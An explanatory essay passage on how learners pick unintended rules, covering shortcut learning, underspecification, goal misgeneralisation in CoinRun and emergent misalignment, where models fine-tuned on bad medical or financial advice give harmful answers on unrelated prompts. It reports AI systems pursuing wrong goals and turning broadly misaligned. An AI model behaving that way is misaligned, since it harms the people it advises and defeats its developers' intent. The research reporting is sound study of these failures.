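If we know that a person chose the rule, our assumption is about people, and we can often check it. We can ask the teacher for another example, or ask what the rule is. We can look at other puzzles by the same author, or see what rules a hundred people choose when they set a puzzle of this kind. Wason's students would have done much better if they had known what sort of experiment they were in.

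None of this applies when no person chose the rule, as with how a drug's effect depends on its dose or how fast a metal expands when heated. A prior over human choices is then relevant only as far as people's sense of a natural rule happens to match nature. Quine thought evolution would have ensured such a match for simple similarities. The prior can also mislead. Astronomers spent some two thousand years building planetary motions out of circles, which a person designing the heavens might choose, before Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses.

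Many datasets mix the two cases. In a hospital's records, staff decided what each code means, so it makes sense to ask what a person would have intended by it. The same records show which patients recovered, and nobody designed the rule that determines recovery.

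## What happens when the simplest fitting rule is not the intended one?

A network trained to find pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the network had learned to recognise almost perfectly which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital alone was a fairly good guide to the diagnosis, and the network largely relied on it instead of learning the rule about lungs that the developers intended.

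Developers normally test a network on held-out data, which are cases from the same source that they kept out of training. Such a test is poor at exposing a rule like this. If two rules disagree on a fraction p of the cases the source produces, a test of m cases includes at least one disagreement with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. When p is one in 100,000 and m is 10,000, that probability is only about 10 per cent. If the rules never disagree on cases from the source, p is zero and no test from that source can distinguish them, whatever its size. The error bounds for i.i.d. data still hold, because they only concern cases from that source.

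### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues use the word *shortcut* for a rule that passes tests on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their small example, the training pictures showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard three-layer network scored well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, so it had been sorting by position.

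People would normally go by shape, but the network's rule also fit the training pictures, and nothing in them showed that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The easiest rule to learn therefore depends on the architecture, much as the length of a program depends on the language.

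Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, although they seemed to be using subtle differences in its colour. That was surprising because rats have very crude colour vision, and the apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways. The learner's bias therefore does not always pick the same rule. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, and they looked for differences between those models outside that data.

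One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The experiment also used 30 copies of BiT, a model that had already learned from a much larger collection of images, and these differed only in the last stage of training. The *stress tests* for all the copies included corrupted versions of the ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies, both in per cent.

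| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures also barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. So the training data and the network's bias together still allowed several rules, and the random seed determined which one a developer got.

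The same thing happened with systems meant for real use. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more in performance on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Copies of the language model BERT were about equally good at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they differed greatly in how strongly they associated professions with men or women.

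D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong rule scores best on the data. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion that worries them, and one diagnostic network relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may use information that isn't in the picture, so the most accurate rule for those pictures has to use the ink. Retraining with another seed won't help. In an underspecified case, however, a rule that works elsewhere may score just as well as the others, and the developer needs a way to identify it.

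### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, so a wrong rule can take the form of a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

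"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may be easier to learn than the real one because it depends on simpler features or gives feedback more often. They call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, and worry about it more than about incompetence because a capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

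It is less clear how completely the agent ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. A player running right will often hit the coin by accident, and the agent may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

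In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether this counts as a success or a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines. The reward during training was correct for either goal.

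These agents behaved consistently across random seeds, unlike the image classifiers. A developer who trained ten CoinRun agents and compared them would probably have found that all ten ran to the right.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The puzzles in ARC make this problem easier to study because each has a definite intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same style, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for the output grid and the rule in words. Members of the team judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit.

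In one puzzle the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the least frequent values and returned the second smallest of them. This happened to give the right answer, so a grader who checked only the grids would have given it full credit.

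The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code. They received each puzzle either as a grid of numbers or as a picture.

| Model | Correct grids (numbers) | Of these, share with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids (pictures) | Correct grids or not, intended rule stated (pictures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
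| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73 per cent of the grids right, and only about 7 per cent of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The models' scores overstated how often they had found the intended rule when the grids were given as numbers. The scores understated it when the grids were given as pictures, because the models often described the right rule but failed to draw the grid.

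The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. People saw colours rather than the numbers standing for them, so the numbers could not distract them. The team also couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, although the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the team checked. The gap between 7 per cent and 27 per cent is still large enough to take seriously, at least for models of that generation.

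Researchers can check whether a correct answer reflects the intended rule by asking the model to state its rule or by testing the same rule on many inputs. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs. The best of the open-weight models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one input in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. A benchmark with one test input per puzzle would therefore often credit a model with a rule it can't apply reliably.

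This doesn't show that the rule was wrong in all the remaining puzzles. A solver that had the right rule but a 5 per cent chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. But another experiment suggests that the number of examples matters a lot. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle it got 17.6 per cent of the test inputs right, and with 24 it got 77.4 per cent, ahead of every large model they tested. The share of puzzles with all ten inputs right rose from 2 to 58.3 per cent. The researchers had checked by hand that three examples made each rule unambiguous, but that check could only show that the rule was unambiguous to a person.

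### Bad advice on one subject

Language models can also learn a broader rule than their trainers intended. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced it in 2025 with other datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

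In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on the medical data gave misaligned answers to prompts outside their training subject 26.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 34.5 per cent for models trained on the financial data and 27.3 per cent for those trained on the sports data.

Two of the rules that fit the medical data are "give bad advice about medicine and otherwise behave as before" and "give bad advice". Which one is simpler had to be tested. The narrow rule resembles the patched program Q, which suggests that the broad rule is simpler, but the model already behaved well on everything else before fine-tuning, so leaving that behavior alone might have been the simpler change.

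According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a generally misaligned solution much easier to reach than a narrowly misaligned one in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They measured this by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution gets a low training loss from a small change to the weights. A stable one keeps its low loss when the weights are slightly perturbed. Neither measures program length, though efficiency is close to the idea that a rule is simple if it needs only small weights.

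Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the general solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using five schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A schedule that led to a narrower rule should have produced a model that fitted the financial data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful case of this, and the apparent differences shrank as they collected more answers. This is modest evidence, since they varied only the schedule and all the runs may have reached the same solution.

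"General" may also be too strong a word for what these models learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The rate of misaligned answers also fell by about half on average when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content.

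The learned rule is probably closer to "misbehave on prompts like these" than to "misbehave everywhere", and what counts as "like these" depends on which prompts the model represents as similar. A person would put questions about blood donation and investments under different subjects, but both are requests for advice. The internal changes also differ between datasets. Removing a direction of internal activity associated with misalignment from a medical-advice model cut its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the corresponding direction found in an insecure-code model raised them to 15.28 per cent.

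Researchers can be misled by shortcuts in their own datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They worked mainly with one model, but anyone comparing "good" and "bad" training data should probably check for such differences.

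### Adding examples that separate the rules

The obvious remedy is to include training cases on which the rules disagree. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, even though the change did little to penalise an agent that always ran right. Such an agent would still have collected the coin in nearly all the other levels, and by accident in perhaps half of the randomised ones, so it would have missed only about one coin in a hundred because of the change. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it everywhere.

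Variety isn't always so effective. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The compression account by Marty and colleagues helps explain why a few such examples can do more than many ordinary ones. In the earlier illustration, the shape rule took 1,200 more bits to describe than the colour rule but saved 0.2 bits per label, so it overtook the colour rule after 6,000 examples. If misleading colours raise that saving to 0.4 bits, the switch comes at 1,200 / 0.4 = 3,000 examples. Adding more data from the original source leaves the switching point at 6,000.

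This remedy works only if somebody has thought of the wrong rule, or has at least varied the right feature. Moving the stars and moons around rules out the position rule but not the one based on counting white pixels. Deleting a cue from the data can fail too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a recruitment tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Since infinitely many rules fit any finite sample, no finite list of separating examples can rule out every wrong one.

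### Comparing several models

Someone who can't guess which wrong rule a model might learn could train several models and watch for cases where they disagree. Results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such disagreement can warn of a problem. Two separately trained ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. Part of this gap comes from the kinds of object in ObjectNet, but the models disagreed on only about 25 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures of those same kinds.

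A person has to examine the flagged cases, because an alarm doesn't show which model is right. If half of all pictures are flagged, the system doesn't save much work.

The method also assumes that the set contains models with different rules. If each model independently has a 50 per cent chance of learning the shortcut, the chance that ten models all learn it is about one in 1,000. But if the training procedure favours the shortcut so strongly that each model has a 99 per cent chance, all ten learn it about 90 per cent of the time, and they agree with one another while being wrong. The CoinRun agents seem to be such a case. Retraining with new seeds is then not enough, and the models have to be trained to differ from one another, as Teney and others proposed in 2022. But models can differ in many ways, and somebody still has to make it likely that one of them learns the intended rule.

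### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Sometimes the designer's stated objective is itself wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the last word. The reasoning resembles a learner's reasoning about a teacher:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(designer states it | true objective) × P(true objective).

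The first factor on the right depends on the environment the designer was working in. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that designers are likely to choose a stated objective if it leads to behaviour they would truly value in the *training* environment.

Suppose a designer rewards a delivery robot for each parcel and subtracts a little for each metre of gravel. The designer tests this objective in a yard without flower beds and leaves flowers out of it, so a robot that takes the objective literally sees no penalty for driving over them. The true objective might score driving over flowers at −10, 0 or +10. The same behaviour is best in that yard under all three scores, so the designer would have been equally likely to write the same objective whichever score was correct. The missing term is therefore no evidence that flowers don't matter. A robot that reasons this way stays uncertain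 about flowers, and if it also avoids places where its estimate of the reward is very uncertain, it drives around the beds.

For this to work, the robot must be able to represent flowers separately from, say, grass. The true objective must be among the candidates it considers, and a cautious route must exist. The method also relies on a model of how designers behave, which could be wrong about a particular designer.

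A better-stated objective wouldn't have fixed the CoinRun agent as trained. The stated objective was already correct, because the game rewarded only the coin. Training had produced habits that fitted this objective, but the agent didn't use the objective itself to select where to run.

### Teaching the reasons

A designer can also explain why some conduct is right, hoping the model will extend the reasons to new cases. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested versions of this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the company's "constitution", which sets out how Claude should act and why.

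Training directly on cases that closely resembled the test raised the score on that test but didn't improve the results of separate audits, as one would expect if the model had learned a rule about only that type of case. Advice to other people looks much less like the test, so an improvement there is better evidence of a broader rule.

The method assumes that the same rule leads the model to give good advice and to behave well. But a model that has learned "recommend honesty when somebody asks" fits the advice data perfectly and may still lie, as a person who gives excellent advice about honesty can.

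Jack Lindsey, of the same company, was less encouraging in a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues describe particular kinds of training that carried over and Lindsey describes what often happens. But nobody has yet fully explained why fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad advice can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of that advice, while deliberate training in good conduct often affects only situations like those it covered.
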